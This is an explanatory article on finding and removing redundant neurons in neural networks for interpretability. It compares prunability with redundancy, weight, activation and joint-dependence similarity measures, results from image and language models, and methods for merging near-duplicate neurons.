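# Removing similar neurons to make a neural network easier to interpret, and how this can distort the network

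## Redundant neurons and the reasons for removing them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the outputs are good, and nobody decides what any single neuron will do. Many trained networks have more neurons than their task requires. Some neurons duplicate others, and some have almost no effect on the output. Engineers have been deleting such neurons since the late 1980s, mostly to get smaller networks that perform better on new data. Deleting them might also help researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, by leaving fewer parts to explain.

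### Neurons, activations and deletions

Most neurons sit in hidden layers, between the input and the output. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers arriving from the layer before it, applies a fixed nonlinear function to that sum, and passes on the result, which is its activation. If a hidden layer has n neurons with activations h₁ to hₙ, a unit in the next layer receives

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

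where wᵢ is the outgoing weight from neuron i to that unit and b is a constant called the bias. So a neuron's contribution is its activation times its outgoing weight. In image networks the neuron is usually a filter, which applies the same incoming weights at every position in the picture, and the same kind of sum describes what it passes on.

To compare two neurons, a researcher runs the network on a collection of inputs, called the probe set, and records each neuron's activation on each input. The list of values for one neuron is its activation vector. Evans (2018), in *Pruning the fully connected layers of a convolutional neural network “by distinctiveness”*, used every training example as a probe, so each neuron in a classifier of handwritten letters had a vector with 124,800 entries. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) also represents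 neurons by their activation vectors, and first standardises each vector so that two neurons with the same pattern of response count as similar even when one has much larger activations. Two neurons that respond alike on the whole probe set may still respond differently to an input outside it.

Ablating a neuron means overwriting its activation, typically with zero or with its average, to see how the output changes. Pruning deletes the neuron permanently. In the sum above, setting a neuron to zero is equivalent to deleting it, and setting it to its average is equivalent to deleting it and adding its average contribution to the bias. Merging replaces two or more neurons with one and adjusts the remaining neuron's outgoing weights to compensate for those removed.

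### Redundant is different from prunable

A network may still need a neuron that duplicates another. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) calls a neuron prunable if deleting it, with no other adjustment, leaves the output much the same. It calls a neuron redundant if its activation can be computed as a linear combination (a weighted sum) of the activations of other neurons in its layer.

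Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation h, and their outgoing weights to the next unit are 2 and 3. Together they contribute 5h. B is redundant because its activation can be inferred from A's, but pruning it would reduce the contribution to 2h. Merging the neurons, by deleting B and raising A's weight to 5, keeps the contribution at exactly 5h.

A neuron can also be prunable without being redundant. Suppose a neuron C is active only on pictures of bicycles, and no other neuron or combination of neurons in its layer has that pattern. If C's outgoing weights are all zero, removing it doesn't change the network's output. A search for similar neurons will miss C, but an ablation test will find it. The ablation test will also mark B as important, even though removing B loses no information from the layer.

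Casper and colleagues prove that redundancy and prunability are independent by building networks that are twice as wide as a given network but compute the same function. If the added neurons have zero outgoing weights, the network becomes more prunable. It also becomes more redundant if those neurons are copies of existing ones, but not if they are unrelated. To make the network more redundant but not more prunable, the researchers duplicate the neurons and give the copies large weights that mostly cancel out, so that deleting any one copy disrupts the output.

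The difference between these constructed networks also appears in trained ones. The same researchers trained AlexNet image classifiers of several widths, using either low-variance or high-variance random starting weights and keeping the rest of the training the same. With low-variance weights, the wider networks withstood random ablation much better than the narrow ones, while correlations between neurons rose only slightly. With high-variance weights, correlations rose much more and robustness improved less. The kind of surplus a network has can apparently depend on the variance of its starting weights.

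The word "linear" in the definition also matters. Suppose a layer has three on/off neurons and four possible inputs. Each input produces a different combination of values in neurons a and b, and c is on when exactly one of them is on. Although a and b determine c, a simple threshold unit in the next layer can detect the "exactly one" case from c but not from any weighted sum of a and b. In pruning work dating from 1988, Sietsma and Dow allowed neurons like c to be removed, but had to allow for extra hidden layers to repair the damage. The usual result was a narrower network with more layers, which is not obviously easier to interpret.

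Neurons that can each be pruned alone may also not be prunable together. Suppose a unit in the next layer switches on whenever its input exceeds 1, and two identical neurons each supply 2. Removing either neuron doesn't affect whether the unit switches on, but if both are removed, it stays off. Casper and colleagues therefore treat the prunability of a set of neurons separately from the prunability of its members.

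### The interpretability argument and its assumptions

The first reason to remove similar neurons is to reduce the work of interpreting the network. Somebody who wants to explain a network neuron by neuron has to find out what each one responds to, how it affects the output, and how the neurons interact. A layer of 250 neurons contains 31,125 pairs, and a layer of 125 contains 7,750. Halving the layer therefore halves the number of neurons to label and cuts the number of pairs to check by about three quarters.

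Researchers also remove similar neurons in the hope of having one neuron per function. If five neurons all respond to the same curved edge, a researcher who studies one of them has found only a fifth of the curve detector, and ablating that neuron may do little because the other four remain. Merging the five into one would let the researcher inspect or switch off the curve detector in a single place. This reasoning assumes that the smaller network behaves as the original did, so that an explanation of the smaller network also explains the original.

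That final step requires fidelity, meaning that the two networks' outputs match closely on each input. Equal accuracy is not enough, because two networks can each classify 90% of a test set correctly and be wrong about different images. Casper and colleagues use a version of fidelity to measure prunability. They count the test examples whose predicted labels stay the same after ablation, whether or not those labels were right.

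Removing duplicate neurons may still not leave one neuron per function. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) points out that neurons often respond to several quite distinct concepts, especially in language models. If a neuron is active for both legal citations and the names of fish, merging it with its duplicate leaves one neuron that is still active for both. Merging therefore reduces the number of neurons to label without making the remaining ones easier to label.

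The argument for removing similar neurons rests on two assumptions. One is that neurons with similar activations play the same role. But a neuron's contribution depends on its outgoing weights as well as its activation, so neurons with similar activations can affect the network differently. The weights can't replace the activations either. *Indicators of hidden neuron functionality* (Gedeon, 1995) tried to identify interchangeable neurons in an image-compression network from its weights alone, which would have taken less computation than recording activations, and concluded that the weights were not sufficient.

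The other assumption is that removing a neuron leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. This is exactly true for the merger of A and B above. It is doubtful when the neurons are only similar, or when a third neuron had its effect only in combination with the removed one.

### Where the idea came from

Early work on pruning aimed to make networks generalise better and had little to do with explaining them. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Pruning Algorithms*, give its rule of thumb, which is to use the smallest system that will fit the data. Since nobody knows the right size beforehand, one can train a network that is too big and cut it down. Sietsma and Dow had the designer inspect a trained network by hand, remove neurons with constant output and combine those with highly correlated responses. Burkitt, in *Optimization of the Architecture of Feed-forward Neural Networks with Hidden Layers*,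 automated the combining. He added auxiliary units with their own training cost to fuse the redundant neurons, and these units vanished once the method had converged.

Gedeon and Harris gave the fullest inventory of what there was to remove, in a paper of 1991. In the account by Xu, in *Hidden Neurons Reduction Practice on Classification Tasks*, they distinguished four classes of unnecessary unit:

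- Single neurons without a function, because their weights are zero or very small or because they are always on or always off. These can go, with a correction to the bias if the neuron was supplying a constant.
- Similar neurons, which have identical outputs for every input. One stays and takes over the outgoing weights of the others.
- Groups that have no effect when they act together. A group of two is a complementary pair, and the whole group goes.
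- Groups that together produce a constant effect. These go too, and the bias absorbs the constant.

The two kinds of group are defined by their joint effect, but the test for a complementary pair checks whether two activation vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Neurons with the same activations can have different joint effects, depending on their outgoing weights. Suppose activations run from 0 to 1 and neuron E always equals 1 minus neuron D. If both have an outgoing weight of 3, they contribute 3D + 3(1 − D), which is always 3, so a change to the bias can replace them perfectly. If D's weight is 3 and E's is 1, they contribute 1 + 2D, and deleting both loses whatever D was detecting.

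Xu's program deleted complementary pairs without checking their outgoing weights. In one of Xu's tests, a network with nine hidden neurons predicted whether runs of a climate model would crash. Removing two neurons lowered its accuracy from 97.22% to an average of 93.67%, or about six more errors on 180 test cases. Xu suspected that some of the remaining neurons had been working together with the deleted ones. That is plausible, but ignoring the outgoing weights might also explain the loss, and the experiment is too small to distinguish the two explanations.

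Evans got better results on the handwritten letters. With the most successful setting, the hidden layer shrank from 250 neurons to an average of 220, and accuracy rose slightly, from 94.25% to 94.52%. But Evans pruned on every second pass through the data during training, so the remaining neurons could readjust after each deletion. This is good for an engineer but a problem for someone who wants to understand the original 250-neuron network, because the rest of the computation could change.

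By 1995 Gedeon was listing rule extraction, which tries to turn a trained network into readable rules, among the uses of pruning. Two more ambitious versions of this idea were proposed in 2022 during research sprints at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. Both start from the observation that very different settings of a network's weights can do a task equally well. Training minimises the loss, a measure of error on the training data. In a network with far more weights than it needs, the settings with the lowest loss may form one connected region, a "Rashomon ridge", along which the weights can change without changing the loss. Garipov and colleagues had found in 2018 that a simple curve of low loss often connects two separately trained networks.

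One of the two teams proposed searching the ridge for an optimal network that is also interpretable, using prunability as a practical proxy for interpretability. A neuron can be removed if all its outgoing weights are zero, and the networks that meet this condition form a simple surface in weight space. The team would find a point where that surface meets the ridge, delete the neuron there, and repeat until no network on the ridge has a removable neuron. The team did not get as far as running this procedure, but it reproduced a connecting curve for a small image network and took some measurements along it.

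Udell, Park and NickyP (2022), in *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, went further in both theory and experiment. They define a network's skeleton as the weights and neurons whose removal would ruin its loss, and they conjectured that all networks on a ridge share one skeleton. Their reasoning was that a network which changes only in small steps, and never gets worse on the way, has no opportunity to swap one internal mechanism for another (they concede that a network with two working skeletons would break the argument). To expose the skeleton they continued training with a modified loss,

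(1 − λ) × loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

in which λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price of large weights. This pushes many weights towards zero. They then deleted every weight smaller than a threshold, at most 0.05. The cuts fell on individual weights, which is a finer operation than deleting whole neurons.

Udell and colleagues started from two networks that sorted small photographs into ten categories, and pruning barely affected their accuracy. If both had shrunk to the same skeleton, they should also have agreed on inputs unlike anything in their training. To test this, Udell and colleagues showed the networks handwritten digits and compared their predictions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for predictions in the same proportions. Most pairs of networks scored above 0.6, but they did not clearly converge as pruning proceeded, and the team concluded that the data did not support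 a shared skeleton. Higher pruning thresholds also changed a network's responses to the digits more, even though accuracy on the photographs held up. Evidently, a network can lose a good part of its weights and stay accurate on the task it was trained for, yet behave differently on other inputs. When does removing a similar neuron simplify a network, and when does it produce a different one?

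## How similar neurons are found, and how many there are

Researchers compare neurons by their incoming weights, their activations, or their effect on later layers. Two neurons can match closely on one measure but hardly match on another, so a count of similar neurons means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

### Comparing incoming weights

The cheapest comparison needs no data, only the trained weights. If vᵢ is the list of weights coming into neuron i, the cosine similarity of neurons i and j is

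cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the list vᵢ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. This suits a very common kind of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change.

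RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller, in *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, applied this measure to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one design, every neuron in the first hidden layer received every pixel. They trained versions with 100, 500 and 1,000 neurons in that layer, linked all pairs of neurons whose cosine exceeded a threshold, and counted each linked cluster as one group. At a threshold of 0.9, the 100 neurons formed 91 groups, the 500 formed 277, and the 1,000 formed 356. If one neuron could replace each group, 9% of the neurons in the smallest layer and 64% in the largest would be surplus. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, made little difference. Even at a dropout rate of 0.8, the 1,000 neurons formed 384 groups. Convolutional networks, whose filters each cover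 a small patch of the picture, had few near-duplicates in their first layer and none in later ones.

The 64% may be too high because two neurons can be put in the same group without being similar to each other. If neuron 1 is similar to neuron 2, and neuron 2 to neuron 3, all three are put in one group, although the cosine between neurons 1 and 3 could be as low as 0.62. When RoyChowdhury and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8, some groups contained filters that looked clearly different.

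Matching weights also don't guarantee matching activations. The cosine leaves out the bias, so a neuron that fires whenever its weighted sum is above 0 and one that fires only when the same sum is above 5 count as identical. When inputs are correlated, neurons with different weights can have the same activations. If two pixels always have the same brightness, a neuron that takes input only from the first and one that takes input only from the second have a cosine of 0 but the same activations.

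The number of similar neurons also changes during training. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tracked the 500-neuron layer as it trained. Its weight lists started out random and nearly perpendicular to one another. Clusters of similar neurons appeared around the first sharp fall in the loss. The neurons then gradually became less similar, though many duplicates remained at the end.

### Comparing activations

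The same formula works on activation vectors, which record what each neuron did on the probe set. Suppose the probe set has four inputs, and three neurons give

A = (1, 2, 0, 3)
B = (2, 4, 0, 6)
C = (1, 2, 0, 0)

B is always twice A, so their cosine is 1. For A and C, the products add up to 1 + 4 = 5 and the lengths are √14 and √5, which gives a cosine of 5/√70, or about 0.60. Without the fourth input, A and C are both (1, 2, 0), and their cosine rises to 1. Whether C counts as a duplicate of A therefore depends on whether the researcher included an input like the fourth.

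A larger probe set does not necessarily solve this. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on 9,999 inputs, but on one rare input the first has an activation of 3 and the second 0. Their cosine similarity is above 0.999, so they would count as duplicates under any practical threshold, even though the probe set includes the input on which they differ.

Gedeon and Harris's version of this measure, which they called distinctiveness, converts the cosine to an angle. Their neurons had activations between 0 and 1, and vectors with no negative entries can't be more than 90° apart. So they subtracted 0.5, the midpoint of the range, from every activation before measuring, which allows angles up to 180°. Their method treats two neurons less than 15° apart as similar and removes one of them, and treats two neurons more than 165° apart as complementary and removes both.

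ReLU activations have no upper limit and hence no midpoint. Evans instead measured angles from the mean activation, which changed during training, and warned that the angles are sensitive to this choice. In the example, the angle between A and C is 53° measured from zero, but 82° after subtracting each neuron's mean. A 15° threshold in one study is therefore not equivalent to a 15° threshold in another that measures from a different point.

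The same threshold can also affect networks differently. Evans started with 250 neurons and ended with an average of 234 at a threshold of 15° and 216 at 30°, with accuracy slightly above the unpruned network's at both. Sun, in *Progressive Distinctiveness Based Reduction for Multilayer Neural Network with Unbalanced Data*, pruned both hidden layers of a network that predicted which credit-card customers would default. Its accuracy was about 74% without pruning, 74.0% at a threshold of 15°, 70.8% at 25° and 59.6% at 45°. By 45°, it no longer correctly identified any defaulters. The difference may be partly because Evans's network kept training between deletions, while Sun's had only one period of retraining, between pruning the first layer and the second.

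Evans also noticed that most of the pruning happened in the first few rounds. RoyChowdhury and colleagues saw clusters of similar neurons at the same stage in their network, before the neurons diverged. Early merging may therefore combine neurons that would otherwise have become different.

Correlation, the measure most common in recent work, is the cosine after subtracting each neuron's mean:

r = Σ (aₓ − ā)(bₓ − b̄) / √( Σ (aₓ − ā)² × Σ (bₓ − b̄)² )

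Here aₓ and bₓ are the two activations on input x, ā and b̄ are their means, and the sums run over the probe set. Subtracting the means makes sense for pruning because the next layer's bias can absorb any constant difference between two neurons. It can also change the measured similarity considerably. A and C have a correlation of only 0.13, compared with a cosine of 0.60, because much of their cosine came from both having positive means. A correlation of −1 is as useful as 1 for finding redundancy, since either neuron can then be computed by scaling the other and adding a constant. Correlation measures only linear relationships.

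A looser kind of similarity is agreement about which inputs switch the neurons on. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call two ReLUs synchronised if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. In symbols, let rᵢ(x) be 1 if neuron i is on for input x and 0 if it is off. Neurons i and j are synchronised if rᵢ(x) = rⱼ(x) for every x. Add a fourth neuron, D = (3, 1, 0, 1), to the example and compare each neuron with A:

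| Compared with A | Cosine | Correlation | Inputs where both are on or both are off |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = (2, 4, 0, 6) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| C = (1, 2, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.13 | 3 of 4 |
| D = (3, 1, 0, 1) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 4 of 4 |

A and D are perfectly synchronised but almost uncorrelated, and deleting D while keeping A would lose information. However, a synchronised pair can sometimes be replaced by two simpler neurons. Suppose two variables p and q always have the same sign, and two neurons compute ReLU(p + q) and ReLU(p + 3q). Both are on exactly when p and q are positive. If a unit in the next layer receives them with outgoing weights of 1 and 1, it gets 2p + 4q on those inputs and 0 on the rest. Two neurons computing ReLU(p) and ReLU(q), with outgoing weights of 2 and 4, would supply the same total. The layer would still have two neurons, but each would read one variable instead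 of two.

Bushnaq and colleagues think this kind of rewriting is likely to make a network easier to interpret, because it can leave fewer connections to explain. A search for similar activations would miss the pair. But the rewriting is valid only while p and q have the same sign. On a new input where p is positive and q is negative, the old and new neurons would give different totals.

### Dependence among many neurons

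Sun pointed out that comparing neurons two at a time misses redundancy spread over a larger group. The general condition for such redundancy is that some weighted sum of the layer's activations is zero on every input:

c₁h₁(x) + c₂h₂(x) + … + cₙhₙ(x) = 0 for every x

where the cs are fixed numbers, not all zero. Any neuron whose c is not zero can then be computed from the others.

Such a neuron need not resemble any other neuron in the layer. For example, if k neurons have equally long activation vectors and are never active at the same time, another neuron that outputs their sum is perfectly redundant, but its cosine with each of them is only 1/√k. With 25 neurons in the sum, the cosine is 0.2, or an angle of 78°, which is too low a similarity to meet any pairwise threshold in use.

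Researchers find these cases by analyzing the whole layer at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combination of neurons whose activations vary most over the probe set, then the combination that varies most among the directions perpendicular to it, and so on. If 120 of these components account for all the variation in a layer of 500 neurons, then 380 of the neurons are redundant. PCA doesn't identify which 380. In the example of 25 neurons and their sum, one could remove the sum or any one of the 25.

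Bushnaq and colleagues connect this to the number of weights that matter. They count the directions in which a network's weights can change without changing its output on any training input, and call a network with many such directions degenerate. This standard is stricter than equal loss, which was used for the Rashomon ridge. Suppose h₃ = h₁ + h₂. For each unit in the next layer, one can add any number t to the weights from neurons 1 and 2 and subtract t from the weight from neuron 3 without changing the unit's input. Since t can differ between units, a single dependence gives 100 directions of this kind if the next layer has 100 units.

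A block of s synchronised neurons also contributes up to s² free directions. Of these, s are the trivial ones that every ReLU neuron has, where its incoming weights go up and its outgoing weights go down in proportion. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect their list of forms of degeneracy to be complete.

Trained networks don't have exact dependences between neurons, so researchers have to decide how much variation to ignore, and variation doesn't reliably measure importance. For example, a neuron whose activation never exceeds 0.01 adds almost nothing to a layer's total variation, but with an outgoing weight of 1,000 it can still contribute 10 to the next layer.

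A dependence found on one set of inputs may also fail on others. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that weight decay, a routine part of training that pushes weights towards zero, should reduce the damage. If a direction never varies in training, weights that depend on it don't improve the network's performance and tend to shrink, so the network ends up insensitive to later variation in that direction. This argument is reasonable for directions that never vary in training, but weaker for those that vary rarely and matter when they do.

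### Comparing effects on later layers

One can also compare two neurons' effects on the rest of the network, most simply by taking the cosine between their outgoing weights. Suppose one neuron detects tabby cats, another detects Siamese cats, and both have the same outgoing weights, which raise the score for "cat". Their cosine is 1, and later layers receive only the sum of their activations. But those activations may be uncorrelated, and deleting either neuron would leave the network unable to recognise one breed.

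A neuron's outgoing weights describe only its effect on the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues include all later layers by using the Jacobian, which gives, for each training input, how much each output would change if the neuron's weighted sum rose slightly. If several neurons' Jacobians are linearly dependent, some combination of small changes to those neurons cancels out by the time it reaches the output. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this may hold only for small changes, because the output can stop changing in proportion as the changes grow.

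In practice, neurons with similar outputs may often have similar inputs too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at a time. A language model described each feature based on the text that activated it most strongly. Across 95,206 pairs of features, those with more similar output directions had more similar descriptions on average. However, these were features rather than neurons, and an average over many pairs allows many exceptions like the two cat detectors.

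### How the surplus grows with width

Casper and colleagues made the largest systematic count in image networks. They trained networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their standard width and measured how quickly the numbers of prunable and redundant neurons grew with width.

For prunability, they ablated increasing numbers of randomly chosen neurons and estimated the point at which 20% of the test examples had changed label. They did this three times and kept the largest result. For redundancy, they applied PCA to each layer and counted how many neurons weren't needed to capture 95% of the variation. The ablations switched off an image filter at individual positions in the picture, while the PCA counted the whole filter as one unit.

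Random ablation understates how many neurons could be removed if they were chosen carefully, but finding the largest removable set is computationally intractable. The PCA figure probably overstates how many could be removed, since the discarded 5% may matter to the output.

Casper and colleagues report a growth factor, which is how many times larger the number of such neurons becomes, on average, each time the network's width doubles. A factor above 2 means that these neurons increase faster than the width. The ranges below show the lowest and highest factors in each set of experiments. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

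| Networks | Prunable neurons | Redundant neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3, on ImageNet | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet56, on CIFAR-10 with true or random labels | 1.97 to 2.69 | 2.21 to 2.59 |
| AlexNet with different regularisers | 2.70 to 2.93 | 2.17 to 2.39 |
| AlexNet with different starting weights | 2.29 to 2.81 | 2.25 to 2.42 |
| Small networks on artificial, uncorrelated inputs | 2.03 to 2.14 | 2.08 to 2.45 |

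On ImageNet, the number of prunable neurons grew much faster than the networks did. If it grows by a factor of 3.15 each time the network doubles in size, four doublings multiply it by about 98, while the network grows 16-fold. The number of redundant neurons on ImageNet grew only as fast as the network, and in Inception-v3 it grew more slowly.

These are growth rates, however, and a quantity can grow fast from a very small base. The neurons that were neither prunable nor redundant by these measures also became more numerous in wider networks, though more slowly. So a wide network differs from a narrow one by more than its prunable and redundant neurons, and removing those probably wouldn't recover the narrow network.

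Redundant neurons are also not evidence that a network has found a simple rule. When Casper and colleagues gave the training images random labels, which the networks could only memorise, the number of redundant neurons still more than doubled with each doubling of width. Regularisers, the standard additions to training that discourage overfitting, had only modest effects on the number of redundant neurons. This was true of data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, separately or together.

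Starting weights had a clearer effect. The low-variance and high-variance AlexNets described earlier were part of a comparison of three standard methods for setting random starting weights. Methods that produced more prunable neurons produced fewer redundant ones. Drawing the weights from a flat distribution instead of a bell-shaped one made little difference, which suggests that the variance is what matters. Two researchers using the same design and data could therefore disagree about whether prunable or redundant neurons are typical, because their software sets the starting weights differently.

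### Redundancy without duplicates

A layer can be highly redundant and still contain no similar neurons. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained a new linear classifier for a different task on a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer. With 20% of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of a ResNet50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's. Different random subsets did about equally well.

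They define diffused redundancy as

DR = 1 − f / N

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons that, on average, reaches a set fraction of the full layer's performance. With that fraction at 90%, the ResNet50 scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and on a task of identifying breeds of pet. One could discard nine neurons in ten at random. On a similar collection with 100 categories the score was 0.50, and on 102 kinds of flower it was 0.20. The same layer is thus very redundant for one purpose and barely redundant for another.

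Duplicates are a possible but weak explanation for why random subsets work. If a layer had five copies each of 400 different neurons, a random fifth of the layer would leave out every copy of about a third of them.

Alternatively, every neuron could be a different mixture of the same underlying signals. Suppose there are 100 independent signals of equal strength, and each of 2,000 neurons adds them up in its own random proportions. The activations of almost any 100 neurons then determine the signals, as 100 equations determine 100 unknowns, and the signals determine the activations of the other 1,900 neurons. But a typical pair of neurons has a correlation of only about 0.1, positive or negative, and practically no pair reaches 0.8. A search for similar pairs therefore finds nothing to drop, even though 1,900 neurons are redundant by the linear definition.

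Nanda and colleagues found evidence that fits this picture. A random subset of more than about 20% of the layer's neurons performed nearly as well as the same number of top principal components, which are the best possible summary of the layer's variation at that size. They also trained a network with a penalty on correlations between neurons, and diffused redundancy hardly changed. If similar pairs had been its source, the penalty would probably have reduced it, although they tried only one strength. Narrowing the layer did reduce it. With only 8 neurons in the last hidden layer, the network needed about 90% of them.

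The new classifier learned outgoing weights from scratch for every subset, so the experiment measures how much information the remaining neurons carry. It doesn't show that the original network would keep working if someone deleted 80% of the layer and changed nothing else.

### Similar neurons in language models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) is the best-known comparison of neurons across language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues took five copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, trained the same way from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then subtracted the correlation expected after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer, and called a neuron universal if the remainder exceeded 0.5. In the medium-sized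 model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified, compared with about 4% in the small one.

Duplicates can be common within a single model even when this figure is low. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates while examining the universal neurons. Several neurons in the same model would fire for one particular word, mostly in the first two layers. They weren't exact copies, since some responded differently to variants of the word.

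In later layers, the researchers found clusters of neurons that raised or lowered the probability of the same set of words, such as years. They suggest that the model combines several imperfect estimates of whether a year comes next. If two such neurons make independent errors of equal size, their average has half the error variance of either one, and removing one as a duplicate would lose that reduction.

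They also found two neurons with nearly opposite outgoing weights, one in the last layer and one in the layer before. Raising the activation of the last-layer neuron made the model less certain about the next word, and raising the other's made it more certain. A search within a single layer would have missed this pair, but searching across layers takes a lot of computation, because even one layer of that model has about 8.4 million pairs of neurons.

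*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison between models to language models with up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers counted two neurons in different models as a match when each was the other's most correlated partner. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplied the matches by only 1.4 to 1.6, so the share of neurons with a match fell by 19% to 29%. This method can't reveal duplicates within a model. If two neurons in one model both resemble the same neuron in a second model, only the closer one can be its match, and the duplicate isn't counted.

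Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared neurons within a layer. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and they expected it to create duplicates by rounding different values to the same one. They counted a pair of neurons as redundant if their correlation was above 0.8 or below −0.8. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had more redundant pairs at full precision than after quantisation, the opposite of what they expected. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, quantisation made only a minor difference. Two models with different results are not enough to establish a trend, and all the models they studied are small by 2026 standards.

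Their count of dead neurons, whose activation stays at or near zero on every input tested, varied far more from model to model. In the first layer they examined, 23% of neurons in OPT-6.7B and 22% in Phi-2 were dead, but at most 0.05% were in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen models. In the middle and last layers, the share was below 0.4% in every model. Correlation cannot find the dead neurons in OPT-6.7B because their activations are always exactly zero, and with no variation the formula divides by zero.

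## How a redundant neuron is removed

The crudest way to remove a neuron is to delete it and change nothing else. Adding the neuron's average contribution to the next layer's bias is enough to make up for the deletion if its activation hardly varies, but not if the neuron is a duplicate whose activation depends on the input, like neuron B in the earlier example.

### Giving the twin the outgoing weight

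With exact duplicates, the remedy is to delete one neuron and add its outgoing weight to the other's. For ReLU neurons this also works when one is a scaled copy of the other. Suppose neuron 1 has incoming weights v and bias c, neuron 2 has incoming weights αv and bias αc, and α is positive. Then for any input x

h₂ = ReLU(αv·x + αc) = α ReLU(v·x + c) = αh₁

If neuron 2's activation h₂ equals αh₁ on every input, and the outgoing weights of neurons 1 and 2 are a and b, together they contribute ah₁ + bh₂ = (a + αb)h₁. Deleting neuron 2 and changing neuron 1's outgoing weight to a + αb therefore leaves the output unchanged on every input, including those outside the probe set.

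The bias has to scale along with the weights, because otherwise the two neurons switch on at different points. α also can't be negative, because the neurons would then be on for opposite inputs. Scaling doesn't work for sigmoid neurons, whose activations rise smoothly from 0 to 1, because doubling the weighted sum doesn't double the activation. Two sigmoid neurons merge exactly if their weights and biases are identical or exactly opposite. In the opposite case, their activations always add up to 1, and the resulting constant can be added to the next layer's biases.

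Trained neurons are almost never exact copies, so a method has to choose which imperfect pair to merge. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, worked out a rule that needs only the weights. If neuron i takes over neuron j's outgoing weight aⱼ, the next unit's input changes by aⱼ(hᵢ − hⱼ). With ReLU or sigmoid neurons, two activations never differ by more than the weighted sums behind them. The squared change is therefore at most

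aⱼ² × ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² × ‖x‖²

where each v now includes the bias. The last factor is the same for every pair, so it can't affect the ranking. Srinivas and Babu drop it, average aⱼ² over all the units in the next layer, and call the result the saliency of the pair. Their method finds the pair with the lowest saliency, deletes neuron j, adds its outgoing weights to neuron i's, updates the scores and repeats. A neuron goes early if it has a near-twin or if its outgoing weights are tiny. For ReLUs, they first rescale each neuron's incoming weights to the same length and adjust the outgoing weights to match, so that scaled copies count as twins.

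When Srinivas and Babu did not add the weight, the method failed completely on a spam classifier with 20 hidden neurons. Their main test used a handwritten-digit classifier with 99% of its weights in a single layer of 500 neurons. The classifier had 99.06% accuracy before they removed any neurons, and they did not retrain it afterwards.

| Neurons removed | Lowest saliency, with added weight | Smallest weights | Random choice |
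|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
| 420 | 98.35% | 96.50% | 91.37% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

In this way, Srinivas and Babu could remove up to about 85% of the network's parameters with a loss of roughly one percentage point of accuracy. On a version of AlexNet, they removed about 35%, or 21.3 million weights, and accuracy fell from 57.84% to 55.6%. They needed no data to choose which neurons to merge. To decide how many to merge on the digits, they could stop when saliency rose sharply. This failed on large networks, so there they compared the accuracy of several pruned versions on held-out images and picked the best.

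Like other comparisons of weights, the rule can also wrongly give a high saliency to two neurons that have identical activations on every input that actually occurs.

### Averaging the neurons

Another method is to replace both neurons of a pair with a new neuron that has the average of their incoming weights and the sum of their outgoing weights. If the two outgoing weights are equal, the new neuron has the same effect as the pair on every input for which both neurons are on or both are off, but not when only one is on. For example, if the weighted sums are 4 and −2, the two ReLUs give 4 and 0, which average 2, but the new neuron applies the ReLU to the average of the weighted sums and gives 1. Unequal outgoing weights cause a different problem. If neuron 2's outgoing weight is zero, deleting it doesn't change the network's output, whereas averaging mixes its unused signal into neuron 1's.

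Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, average whole groups of neurons, a method they call model folding. They form the groups with k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of clusters so that they lie as close as possible to their cluster's average. They represent each neuron by its incoming and outgoing weights together, which makes k-means less likely to group an unused neuron with a used one. They then replace each cluster with one averaged neuron.

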